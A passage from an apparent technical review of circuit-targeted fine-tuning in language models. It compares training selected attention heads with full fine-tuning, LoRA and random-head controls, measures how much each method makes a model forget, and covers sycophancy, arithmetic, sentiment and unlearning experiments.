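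Zhang and colleagues trained on the combined training data from four sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, and used MMLU and CSQA as off-task tests. They trained 32 heads in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B.

| Model | Training | Average gain on the four mathematics sets | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | – | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| | Full | +12.9 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| | 32 heads | +14.6 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
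| Llama-2-13B | None | – | 54.8 | 67.3 |
| | Full | +16.2 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| | 32 heads | +17.9 | 55.0 | 67.2 |

Full fine-tuning lowered each off-task score by about five points, while training only the key heads changed none of them by more than 0.4 points. A knockout test had given some reason to expect this. Removing the key heads cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy on arithmetic prompts by about 70%, but its score on the humanities part of MMLU fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%. This supports the premise that other tasks do not depend on the circuit, though humanities questions are an easy case. The same heads attend to numbers in ordinary prose, so questions about quantities or dates would be a stricter test.

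### How much of the gap comes from the baseline?

Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that head training can, because it can leave the other weights unchanged. In the arithmetic study, it did worse than head training on the off-task tests and also, on average, on the target task. This suggests overfitting or poorly chosen settings. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate (2 × 10⁻⁵), batch size and number of passes through the data (two) for both methods, but a rate that suits 67 million weights may be too high for 6.74 billion. Their rate was four times the one Chen and colleagues used for full fine-tuning on the same family of models.

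In the sycophancy study, pinpoint tuning used twice as many training dialogues as full fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B had 240 steps of pinpoint tuning (7,680 dialogues) or 120 steps of full fine-tuning (3,840 dialogues), in batches of 32. Llama-2-70B had half as many steps with batches twice as large, so the ratio was the same. Chen and colleagues say they stopped each run when its error levelled off. The extra steps can't explain why pinpoint tuning forgot less, because more training normally gives a model more opportunity to drift, but they may explain part of its advantage on the target task. The learning rate for pinpoint tuning on Llama-2-13B is uncertain, because the main text gives 5 × 10⁻⁶, the same as for full fine-tuning, and the appendix gives twice that.

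The learning rate matters more than these details suggest, because pinpoint tuning's advantage disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained three Qwen models. They ran full fine-tuning at 5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, a tenth of the rate they had used for Llama-2 and Mistral, and at 1 × 10⁻⁶ for Qwen-72B, a fifth of that earlier rate. Averaged over the three models and the three off-task tests, scores changed by no more than 0.1 points with either method. Pinpoint tuning did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on GSM8K in all three models.

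This gentler version of full fine-tuning still improved truthfulness, the target task, from 55.1% to 81.6% in Qwen-7B and from 42.8% to 89.1% in Qwen-72B. Pinpoint tuning reached 80.7% and 89.6% in the same models, and was clearly better only in Qwen-14B, by five points. The KL divergence after full fine-tuning was between 0.0011 and 0.0017 in the Qwen models, compared with 0.048 or more in the Llama-2 and Mistral models.

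Chen and colleagues suggest that something in Qwen's original training makes it robust. The lower learning rate used for Qwen is at least as plausible an explanation, but these runs can't separate the two because the model family and the rate changed together. Training Llama-2 at the lower rate would help separate them. For now, the large losses in the first table are evidence about full fine-tuning at one setting, and a developer who tuned the rate to limit forgetting might see much smaller losses.

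### Training more heads and adding MLP layers

Both groups varied which components they trained, and training MLP layers caused more forgetting than training the others. The arithmetic study made more of these comparisons, all on Llama-2-7B.

| Components trained | Weights trained | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.6 | 46.0 |
| 8 heads | 17 million | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| 16 heads | 33 million | 26.5 | 45.8 |
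| 32 heads | 67 million | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 64 heads | 134 million | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| 32 heads and 1 MLP layer | 202 million | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| 32 heads and 3 MLP layers | 473 million | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads and 6 MLP layers | 879 million | 28.2 | 44.9 |
| 32 heads and all MLP layers | 4,396 million | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| Whole model | 6,740 million | 24.6 | 40.5 |

Training more MLP layers raised GSM8K scores slightly each time and lowered MMLU scores by slightly more. Compared with training the heads alone, training all the MLP layers as well raised GSM8K by 1.8 points and lowered MMLU by 2.5. The runs that trained only heads showed no such trend. Training eight heads left MMLU lower than training 32, despite changing a quarter as many weights. Differences of a point could be noise, but these runs don't support the idea that training fewer weights always means less forgetting.

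Going from the last restricted run to the whole model adds 2.3 billion trained weights, nearly 90% of them in attention heads that path patching had not selected. MMLU fell by another 3.4 points and GSM8K by 4.6. One would expect these drops if the unselected heads were the wrong ones to train, but also if the shared learning rate became less suitable as more weights moved together. Zhang and colleagues also enlarged the gradients in the restricted runs, which makes the last two rows less comparable than they look.

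In the sycophancy study, Chen and colleagues added a single MLP layer, the one with the largest direct effect on sycophancy, to the 64 heads they trained in Llama-2-13B. Accuracy before the user's challenge fell from 47.0% to 43.6%, and accuracy afterwards from 47.6% to 43.9%. They concluded that MLP layers are better left frozen. The drop may be partly due to training more weights, because one MLP layer has about 212 million and the 64 heads together have 168 million. But it is also consistent with the overlap figures in the previous section, where MLP layers made up most of the components that every task used.

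### LoRA without a circuit

The arithmetic study has no LoRA baseline. Chen and colleagues ran standard LoRA on Llama-2-13B, as well as LoRA on only the 64 selected heads and a method called DARE.

| Training | Truthfulness | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 64.2 | 33.9 |
| Full | 84.1 | 60.9 | 25.3 |
| DARE | 84.3 | 61.0 | 26.9 |
| Pinpoint | 86.7 | 65.3 | 35.5 |
| LoRA | 79.7 | 66.0 | 37.9 |
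| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 |

LoRA kept slightly more of the model's general ability than pinpoint tuning did. On GSM8K, LoRA scored 37.9%, four points above the original model, and pinpoint tuning scored 35.5%. LoRA scored seven points lower than pinpoint tuning on the target task, so it might have retained more partly because it changed the model's behaviour less. It still raised truthfulness by 61 points, without any information about which heads mattered.

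The last two rows give the cleanest comparison in the study, because both runs used low-rank updates but differed in where those updates could be applied. Restricting them to the selected heads raised truthfulness by 6.5 points and StrategyQA by less than a point, and lowered GSM8K by one point. In this model, choosing the right heads helped the target task and made almost no difference to forgetting. This evidence is thin because it comes from one model and two off-task tests. Chen and colleagues also report only the rank (16) for LoRA, though they list learning rates and step counts for the other methods.

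Chen and colleagues included DARE to test whether changing few weights is enough on its own to limit forgetting. DARE takes the fully tuned model, resets a random 98.71% of its weights to their original values, and multiplies the changes in the rest by 77.5, which is 1 / (1 − 0.9871). The resulting model differs from the original in about as many weights as the pinpoint model does, but it forgot almost as much as the fully tuned model. Chen and colleagues take this to show that one has to identify the relevant components before tuning a small number of weights.

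The experiment does not support that conclusion, because DARE approximates the fully tuned model. The multiplier keeps the average change at each weight the same, since a change of d becomes 77.5 × d with probability 0.0129 and zero otherwise. A component's output sums over thousands of weights, so many of the random errors cancel and the output stays close to what full fine-tuning produced. The resulting update is also larger than the original. The sum of its squared changes is about 77.5 times as large (0.0129 × 77.5²), which makes the update vector nearly nine times as long. A fair test would train a random set of heads from the start and measure retention afterwards.

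LoRA also forgets less than full fine-tuning in work that doesn't involve circuits. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, trained on several tasks in turn. Full fine-tuning lost an average of 19.9 points on the earlier tasks and LoRA lost 0.6, although LoRA also ended with lower average accuracy (59.5% against 64.5%). A method for training circuits therefore has to beat LoRA, not just full fine-tuning, before its advantage can be attributed to its choice of components.

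### Training at the token where a solution goes wrong

The most detailed comparison with LoRA is in *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025). They worked on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems generated from 100 templates by varying the names and numbers. Each of their components is a single MLP neuron or the query, key or value part of an attention head.

Earlier circuit methods compare two possible answers at one position in the text. A worked solution runs over many tokens, so Prakash and colleagues first look for the token where it goes wrong. They collect one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem from the model. The model generates one greedily, always picking the most likely next token, and the other by random sampling. If the greedy solution is correct, they give the model increasingly long openings of the incorrect solution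 and let it finish each one greedily. The pivotal token is the first token that changes the final answer from right to wrong.

In one example from Prakash and colleagues, a year group has 67 pupils, 38 of them girls, and some pupils are absent. The model's solution reaches the words "6 girls were absent, but". If the next token is "the", the model goes on to solve the problem, and if it is "no", the model ends with a wrong answer. The training example consists of the shared opening, the desired token "the" and the undesired token "no". They call this the branching method and compare it with a simpler prefix method, which uses the first token where the two solutions differ. In this problem, that token is a comma in one solution and a full stop in the other, a difference that doesn't affect the answer.

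The next step selects components by learning a mask, much as Rojas Nunez and colleagues did for attention heads. Here, though, the model multiplies each component's output by 1 + m, and training adjusts the m's to minimise

L = −(logit of desired token − logit of undesired token) + λ Σ m

where λ sets the penalty for selecting many components. A component ends with m near 1 if doubling its output makes the desired token more likely by enough to justify the penalty. The mask therefore finds components that help when amplified, which need not be the ones that a knockout test would show the model to need.

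Finally, they train the selected components to minimize the first term of the same formula. Each of the 50 training steps uses the whole set of examples, which contains between 512 and 1,244 with the branching method. They check accuracy on a separate set of problems during training and keep the most accurate version.

The masks from the branching method selected between 0.17% and 1.59% of components, but these percentages understate how much of the model could change, because neurons far outnumber attention heads and dominate the count. In Gemma-2-2B, the mask selected a small share of neurons (about 4,000) but the query part of about 180 of the model's 208 attention heads. Those query matrices alone hold about 106 million weights, or 4% of the model.

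Prakash and colleagues compared the branching method with two alternatives. One was an unmasked version, which skipped the selection step and let every component change, using the same examples and number of steps. The other was LoRA at rank 16 on both the attention and MLP weights. The table gives changes in percentage points for the branching method and LoRA. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

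| Model | Training | GSM-Symbolic (target) | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | MMLU humanities | MMLU science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Masked | +7.4 | +2.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| | Unmasked | +6.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| | LoRA | +4.3 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Masked | +11.4 | +1.3 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| | Unmasked | +12.1 | +1.6 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| | LoRA | +16.8 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
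| OLMo-2-13B | Masked | +4.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| | Unmasked | +4.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| | LoRA | +5.5 | +1.7 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Masked | +5.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| | Unmasked | +6.7 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| | LoRA | +0.7 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

Prakash and colleagues emphasise that masked training did almost no off-task harm, but the same was true of unmasked training. The largest off-task loss was 0.6 points for each. Averaged over all four models and four off-task tests, scores rose by 0.2 points with masked training, 0.3 with unmasked training and 0.2 with LoRA. LoRA had the worst single result, a loss of 2.0 points on TruthfulQA in Gemma-2-2B, but it also had by far the largest gain on the target task in that model.

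The unmasked runs could change the whole model but caused almost no forgetting, unlike full fine-tuning in the 2024 studies, so a mask had little forgetting to prevent. The training data is a likely reason. The model wrote the solutions itself, and each example trains it to change its preference between two tokens that it had produced at that point. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model towards every token of a text that someone else wrote. The runs were also short, and keeping the version with the best validation score guards against overtraining.

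The main exception comes from the prefix method. On Gemma-2-9B, unmasked training with prefix examples lost 4.0 points on TriviaQA, while masked training lost 0.4, with nearly equal gains on the target task (4.2 and 4.1 points). On Gemma-2-2B, the unmasked version also forgot more, losing 1.3 points on TriviaQA and 1.6 on TruthfulQA, but it gained 9.1 points on the target task against 2.9 for the masked version. The two OLMo models showed no consistent difference. Many prefix examples train the model on choices that don't matter, such as a comma over a full stop. A mask may be more useful with noisy examples like these because it limits how many components the noise can affect, but the evidence for this is weak, since only one of the four models showed a large gap.

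The comparison with LoRA is less direct because Prakash and colleagues trained LoRA on between 676 and 2,028 ordinary GSM-Symbolic problems instead of the token pairs. They argue that the token pairs are part of their own method and are too few to train LoRA properly. That is a reasonable way to compare two complete methods, but it means the LoRA rows differ from the others in training data, loss function and which weights could change. They also report an average of three runs for their own method but a single result for LoRA.

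LoRA's results also depended heavily on the learning rate. At the highest rate tested, LoRA cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on GSM-Symbolic from 73.9% to 44.2%. In the same run, TriviaQA rose by 1.6 points, both halves of MMLU rose slightly, and TruthfulQA fell by 2.1 points. Because these four off-task scores changed so little while accuracy on GSM-Symbolic fell by nearly 30 points, small changes in them are weak evidence that a model has kept its other abilities.

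### Later tests of pinpoint tuning

Researchers who have rerun pinpoint tuning have mostly measured sycophancy rather than general ability. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained 48 heads in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. On three tests of whether a model agrees with opinions the user has stated, no score moved by more than 1.5 points. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, who had also found little change on the same tests, with average agreement in Llama-2-13B falling only from 83.5% to 81.3%. Chen and colleagues' method trains models to stand by factual answers, and this transfers poorly to matters of opinion.

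O'Brien and colleagues ran no general-ability benchmarks. Their method, which trains about 3% of MLP neurons, did better on some sycophancy tests, but they warn that it is easy to overtrain so few neurons and cause catastrophic forgetting. If so, training only a few components can concentrate the damage instead of preventing it.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) comes closer to testing retention. It compares pinpoint tuning with an older method that trains a model on questions containing made-up user opinions, so that the model learns to ignore such opinions. Both methods used LoRA on SmolLM3-3B, an open model from Hugging Face, and the same 800 true-or-false questions. Pinpoint tuning confined LoRA to 32 heads. The share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 24% to 3% with pinpoint tuning and to 1% with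 the older method.

Mytsyk and colleagues then changed the instructions, asking each model to predict how others would answer as well as give its own answer. With no user opinion in the prompt, accuracy fell by 15 points after pinpoint tuning and rose by 6 after the older method. They conclude that training only 32 heads on one instruction format taught the model something that did not carry over to another. Unreadable answers count as errors, so some of the drop may be due to formatting, and each method had only one run. Still, both methods used LoRA, and the one restricted to a circuit kept less of the model's earlier ability.

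The choice of training data can also protect a model. In *Sycophancy under Pressure*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on dialogues in which the assistant reasons its way to rejecting a false suggestion. The models became more resistant to pressure without losing accuracy on science questions, and the method doesn't require searching for relevant heads.

Across these experiments, training only selected components causes much less forgetting than full fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates, but only slightly less than LoRA, or no less. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Data*, expect their method to preserve a model's broader knowledge because it freezes everything except 10% of the attention heads. It selects these heads without a causal test, by training for 20 steps on 100 examples and picking the heads whose weights change most. The full method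 also uses the selected heads to choose which 10% of the training data to keep. Using less data, or better data, could reduce forgetting regardless of which heads are trained.

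## Do equally many randomly chosen components protect other tasks as well?

Training only a circuit limits both how many weights can change and which ones. To separate these two effects, researchers train the same number of randomly chosen components with the same data and settings. In the three studies that have run this control, training random components mostly protected other abilities about as well as training the circuit did. The clearest exception is emotion classification, where training a sentiment circuit did better.

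### What a random control can show

If random components protect other tasks as well as the circuit does, training fewer components may help, but it doesn't matter which ones are chosen. If the circuit protects other tasks better, that supports the containment argument. If it protects them worse, the circuit's weights probably conflict with other tasks more than average. These interpretations all assume that training either set improves the target task by a similar amount.

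The gradient algebra described earlier predicts that, at least for small steps, fine-tuning a random tenth of the weights does as much damage per unit of target gain as fine-tuning the whole network. If random components do much less damage than that, conflict between gradients can't be the full explanation. *HFT* (2024) suggests that they do. It proposes freezing a random half of a model's parameters in each round of fine-tuning, and reports that the model keeps more of its earlier abilities and that it makes little difference which half stays frozen.

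Random sets sometimes need to match the circuit in parameter count as well as number of components, because a few extra MLP matrices can make a random set far larger. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), a study of removing facts from models, matched its random sets by parameter count. It also trained random sets of only MLP components, to check whether simply training MLPs would work as well as locating the right ones.

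### Sentiment in four regional languages

Nur'aini and colleagues ran the most detailed comparison. They scored attention heads with contextual decomposition, which splits a head's output into its average over other texts and the remainder, then traces the remainder's effect through the model to the answer. A head's score is how much its remainder raises the logit of the correct sentiment label above the average for the other labels. Starting from the output, they selected the top 10% of heads, then the heads that contributed most to those, and so on for three rounds. Finally, they pruned heads that the circuit didn't need.

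They compared this circuit with three other sets of heads, each the same size as the circuit:

- **Least-relevant heads** have the most negative scores, so they push the model towards wrong labels.
- **Near-zero heads** have almost no effect on the label in either direction.
- **Random heads** come from anywhere outside the circuit.

Each run updated about 2.4% of the model's weights, using 25 to 100 labelled examples in Acehnese, Buginese, Javanese or Minangkabau. Runs made five passes through the data, so the longest had only about 35 steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four languages, four training-set sizes and four seeds. The first score column shows the target task, and the other three show tests in Indonesian.

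| Model | Weights trained | Target languages | Sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| | Circuit | 54.4 | 69.6 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| | Random heads | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |
| | Least-relevant heads | 53.2 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 69.2 |
| | Near-zero heads | 50.5 | 65.5 | 39.4 | 58.7 |
| | LoRA | 50.3 | 73.0 | 41.1 | 48.5 |
| | Full | 55.3 | 62.4 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
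| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 30.1 | 56.0 | 34.5 | 20.0 |
| | Circuit | 58.7 | 77.0 | 36.8 | 68.5 |
| | Random heads | 58.7 | 77.1 | 33.5 | 70.3 |
| | Least-relevant heads | 59.7 | 76.7 | 34.9 | 58.1 |
| | Near-zero heads | 58.0 | 76.3 | 30.9 | 45.3 |
| | LoRA | 55.1 | 73.1 | 38.2 | 32.4 |
| | Full | 60.1 | 71.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The circuit and the random heads learned the target task almost equally well, so their scores on other tasks can be compared fairly. Training random heads preserved slightly more of the smaller model's Indonesian sentiment ability, even though the researchers had located the circuit for that ability. For each point gained on the target languages, the model lost 0.9 points on Indonesian sentiment with circuit training, 0.8 with random heads and 2.0 with full fine-tuning. The gradient algebra, however, predicts the same loss per point gained for random heads and full fine-tuning.

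Emotion classification provides the best evidence that training the circuit protects other tasks better than training random heads. Circuit training scored 4.1 points higher in the smaller model and 3.3 higher in the larger one, and it was ahead for every target language in both. Compared with the original models, circuit training lost one point in the smaller model and gained two in the larger, while training random heads lost five and one. Emotion classification is also the test most similar to sentiment. The circuit may have protected it because both tasks use the same heads in compatible ways, so an update for one suits the other. That would still be a benefit of choosing the circuit, but it would come from the tasks sharing components rather than using separate ones.

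The topic scores measure beneficial spillover more than forgetting. They rose in every run that trained selected heads, in the 3B model from 20% to as much as 70%. The prompt asks for only one of seven labels, so the models probably learned to answer in that form. On topic, the circuit scored five points higher than random heads in the smaller model and 1.8 points lower in the 3B model. Indonesian sentiment in the 3B model also rose in every run. Therefore, only three of the six comparisons between the circuit and random heads on Indonesian tests can show forgetting: sentiment in the smaller model, where random heads did slightly better, and emotion in both models, where the circuit did.

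The other two control sets show that the choice of heads has some effect. When only near-zero heads were fine-tuned, the smaller model learned almost nothing about the target languages, yet its Indonesian sentiment score fell by eight points. The larger model scored 25 points lower on topics with these heads than with random ones. But relevance to sentiment does not predict which set will do well. With heads that push towards the wrong label, the smaller model did as well on topics as it did with the circuit, while the larger model scored ten points lower.

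Small gaps are hard to interpret for two reasons. The results are averages over four seeds with no measure of spread. Some random runs may also have altered heads in the circuit, because groups of heads in these Llama models share key and value matrices, as in Mistral-7B.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same data

Full fine-tuning learned slightly more than circuit training and did far more damage. Its scores on emotion and topic were well below the 20% and 14% that guessing would give, so the models must often have given answers that were not on the list. They may have replied with sentiment labels, which they had just been trained to produce. Full fine-tuning also damaged the smaller model more broadly, raising its perplexity on Indonesian Wikipedia from 14 to 136, while circuit training and LoRA left it at 14. The 3B model's perplexity rose less, from 9.6 to 16.1.

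LoRA preserved performance on Indonesian sentiment and emotion better than circuit training did in the smaller model, but it gained only half a point on the target task. In the larger model, it gained 25 points on the target task, against 29 for circuit training, and had the best emotion score of any method. Nur'aini and colleagues count LoRA's low topic scores as weaker retention. But LoRA raised the topic score by 12 points in the 3B model, so there it improved topic classification less than circuit training did rather than causing forgetting.

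Nur'aini and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for every method and say they did not tune the baselines. The random heads are a better comparison than either baseline in this respect, because they have the same number of weights as the circuit and probably suit the same rate.

### Training the normalisation weights as well

All the runs on selected heads also trained the model's normalisation weights, which every task uses because they rescale each entry of the residual stream before every attention and MLP step. Training these weights made a clear difference, even though the 1B model has only about 68,000 of them, or 0.2% of the weights trained in a circuit run.

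| Weights trained (Llama-3.2-1B) | Target languages | Indonesian sentiment | Emotion | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 73.5 | 41.3 | 51.3 |
| Normalisation only | 50.7 | 73.8 | 41.0 | 51.7 |
| Circuit only | 54.2 | 71.9 | 41.3 | 67.5 |
| Circuit and normalisation | 54.4 | 69.6 | 40.2 | 69.3 |
| Random heads only | 53.4 | 71.8 | 36.7 | 64.4 |
| Random heads and normalisation | 53.6 | 70.3 | 36.1 | 64.3 |

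Training the normalisation weights along with the circuit lowered the Indonesian sentiment score from 71.9% to 69.6% and raised the target score by only 0.2 points. Doing the same with the other three sets of heads also lowered the Indonesian sentiment score, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Training the normalisation weights alone did not lower it, so the drop came from training them together with the heads. A few weights that every task uses can therefore cause forgetting out of proportion to their number.

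With those weights frozen, tuning the circuit and tuning random heads preserved performance on Indonesian sentiment almost equally (71.9% and 71.8%). The circuit still had a 4.6-point advantage on emotion, and the circuit-only run had no loss on that task.

### A harder task

Nur'aini and colleagues repeated the experiment on XNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models could hardly do this at first, so the researchers trained them on 250 English examples before locating a circuit. They then trained the models in Thai, Vietnamese, Spanish or Chinese and measured how much of their English ability they kept. The control row averages the random, least-relevant and near-zero sets.

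| Model | Weights trained | Target languages | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | None after English training | 62.6 | 74.4 |
| | Circuit | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| | Control heads | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| | LoRA | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| | Full | 39.5 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None after English training | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| | Circuit | 46.8 | 47.0 |
| | Control heads | 46.7 | 45.8 |
| | LoRA | 46.3 | 46.4 |
| | Full | 34.1 | 34.1 |

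In Qwen, fine-tuning the control heads improved the target task more than fine-tuning the circuit did, and caused less forgetting. In Llama, both gave the same improvement, but fine-tuning the control heads caused about a point more forgetting. Llama's accuracy, however, was never far above the 33% expected from guessing. Full fine-tuning made both models worse at the target task and at English, evidently because its settings were unsuitable, so it is a weak baseline here. The XNLI results thus show no consistent advantage for the circuit, and they don't test other abilities, such as identifying emotion or topic.

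### Editing a mechanism or recruiting other heads

Nur'aini and colleagues explain why the controls do well by how the model adapts. Training the circuit edits the mechanism that already handles sentiment, while training other heads repurposes capacity that the model was not using for sentiment. On their account, training random heads can preserve Indonesian sentiment well because it leaves the original mechanism unchanged.

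Recruitment would also explain the emotion scores if the recruited heads had previously helped with emotion. Evidence that most heads have several roles suggests that "spare" capacity for one task may be in use for another. However, the experiments don't establish that recruitment took place. A retrained random head might instead send a better signal to the existing circuit, leaving the model still using the old mechanism. Researchers could check by knocking out the original circuit after training the random heads. If the new ability survived, that would support the recruitment account.

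### Random heads and sycophancy

In the sycophancy study, Chen and colleagues ran the training five times on Llama-2-13B, each time on a different random set of 64 heads. They drew each set from the whole model, so by chance it would include two or three of the 64 heads that path patching had selected. The table gives truthfulness (the target score) and first-answer accuracy, which is measured before the user's challenge.

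| Heads trained | Truthfulness | First-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 49.0 |
| 16 located heads | 69.0 | 48.8 |
| 32 located heads | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 64 located heads | 86.7 | 47.0 |
| 64 random heads | 74.1 ± 4.7 | 49.5 ± 0.4 |

Truthfulness, the target of the tuning, rose 13 points more with the selected heads than with the average random set, and results varied widely among the random sets. Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that path patching found the right heads. But tuning the random sets preserved more of the model's ability to answer questions, with 49.5% accuracy against 47.0% for the selected heads.

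Lower target gain explains only part of that difference. The random sets' truthfulness falls between the results for 16 and 32 located heads, and interpolating between those two results gives a first-answer accuracy of about 48.4% at the same truthfulness. The random heads scored about a point higher than that, roughly three times the spread between draws, so in this comparison the located heads forgot slightly more for the same gain. The comparison covers only questions like those in the training dialogues, because the random-head models were not tested on reasoning, mathematics or programming.

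Evidence from reinforcement learning also suggests that the choice of heads matters for the target task. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, ranked heads by the size of their gradients on the target task and trained the top half, the bottom half or a random half. The top half beat the bottom half in every comparison and usually beat the random half. Exceptions included mathematics in Qwen3-1.7B, where random heads reached 38.6% and top-ranked heads 36.7%.

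This ranking selects the heads where a small training step improves the target task most. In the formula for damage per unit of gain, this makes ‖g_A‖² large but does not account for g_A · g_B, the term that determines the harm to another task. A method can therefore identify good places to train without protecting against forgetting.

### Circuits that move during training

One possible reason located components have only a weak advantage is that the circuit changes as the model learns. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B through ten passes of fine-tuning. Each component was a single weight matrix, such as one head's query matrix or one matrix of an MLP layer. The target tasks were arithmetic, Boolean logic, choosing a pronoun of the right gender, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and working out which noun a sentence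 refers to.

Their training objective has two parts:

total loss = loss on the target task + λ × loss on the retained task

The retained task was OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions with four options each, and λ was 1. Every run therefore trained the model to keep its OpenBookQA ability while it learned the target. Ordinary fine-tuning has no term for retaining another task, so these experiments test how well a model can learn one task while rehearsing another, rather than forgetting alone.

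The main measure of change is circuit distance:

CD = Σ | I_after(e) − I_before(e) |

The sum runs over every edge e between components, and I(e) is how much the output logits change when researchers patch that edge. Under full fine-tuning, circuit distance rose substantially, and more for attention matrices than for MLP matrices. It rose even when the researchers used only examples the model already answered correctly.

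The distance measure hardly distinguishes a stronger circuit from a relocated one. A large distance alone therefore can't establish migration, in which the task moves to other components, although *Navigating by Old Maps* interprets it that way. Suppose two edges have effects of 0.4 and 0.1. If both effects double, the distance is 0.5, although the same edges matter in the same proportion. If they swap values instead, the distance is 0.6.

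Circuit stability is the rank correlation between circuits found on two random fifths of the target data. A low value means that the choice of examples greatly affects which edges seem important. Stability was usually lower for attention than for MLPs, so an attention circuit may be a poor guide to training partly because the circuit itself was uncertain.

The third measure, circuit conflict, compares the circuits for the target and retained tasks. The researchers translate each circuit into logical rules, based on whether a component needs all of its inputs or only one of them. A solver then finds the smallest set of rules from the two circuits that cannot all be true at once, and the size of that set is the conflict score.

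### Located, random and full training

*Navigating by Old Maps* compared full fine-tuning with training only 800 located components, about a fifth of the total, and with training 800 random components that had the same proportions of attention and MLP matrices. On arithmetic in Mistral-7B, training the located components worked better than full fine-tuning on both tasks and produced lower conflict, but it had no substantial advantage over training the random ones. Restricted training also did better than full fine-tuning on the other four target tasks.

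Restricted training increased circuit distance relative to full fine-tuning. The paper's explanation is that a circuit mapped at the start misses components the model would have used later, and freezing those forces the model to use less suitable ones for the task. As support, it reports that larger circuits did better, with the best results at 3,000 to 3,500 components, where the located set did better than the random one. The located set's conflict score was slightly worse than the random set's at 800 components (1,247 against 1,212) but better at 3,000 (1,109 against 1,215).

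The gain in accuracy from larger circuits is much less convincing. At every size from 500 to 4,000 components, circuits and random sets both scored between 71% and 76% on arithmetic and between 24% and 27% on the retained questions. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the models did no better than chance on the task they were supposed to retain, and the comparison can't show which components protect it. The paper notes that 3,000 to 3,500 components are nearly 80% of the model's total, so tuning that many is close to full fine-tuning.

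Retention was above chance when the researchers trained models to unlearn WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology, and induction, the skill of completing a name that appeared earlier in the text. Retention is again accuracy on OpenBookQA, and removal is 100 minus accuracy on the material to be unlearned.

| Material to unlearn | Components trained | Removal | Retention | Circuit conflict |
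|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | All | 68.5 | 46.7 | 1,055 |
| | Random | 71.6 | 44.1 | 1,242 |
| | Located | 73.6 | 45.7 | 1,091 |
| Induction | All | 87.3 | 32.4 | 1,233 |
| | Random | 95.2 | 35.9 | 1,153 |
| | Located | 95.5 | 36.7 | 1,129 |

On WMDP-Bio, fine-tuning the located components gave better removal and retention than fine-tuning random ones, but only by about two points. Full fine-tuning retained the most but removed the least. On induction, the located and random sets were within a point of each other. *Navigating by Old Maps* attributes this difference between the tasks to MLP layers, which store much of a model's factual knowledge and whose circuits shifted less during training. If that is right, a circuit should be a better guide for changing facts than for changing skills that depend on attention heads. Two unlearning tasks with such small gaps give only modest support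 for that general rule.

The researchers also ran both tasks without the retained-task loss, which could have tested forgetting directly. But they report only the circuit measures and accuracy on the material being trained on, so these runs don't show how much OpenBookQA ability the models lost.

### Does the knockout test still favour the circuit?

Nur'aini and colleagues accept that random heads sometimes match the circuit, but they attribute this to chance and argue that the circuit is still a better, more principled place to train because knockout tests support it. In the 3B model, knocking out the circuit cut accuracy on Indonesian sentiment by 54%, compared with 4% for the random heads.

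The test partly favoured the circuit from the start, because the pruning step chose heads by a score weighted 70% on faithfulness and 30% on knockout, and the random heads came only from outside the resulting set. Even so, the gap is not always wide. On English XNLI in Qwen, knocking out the circuit cut accuracy by 44%, compared with 33% for random heads.

The knockout scores also don't predict retention. In the 3B model, the random heads had the lowest knockout score of the four sets, but tuning them gave the best results on Indonesian sentiment and topics. The least-relevant heads had a much higher knockout score, 31%, but tuning them gave a result 12 points lower on topics. Emotion is the only test on which the set with the highest knockout score did best in both models, and even there the other three sets don't rank in the order of their knockout scores.

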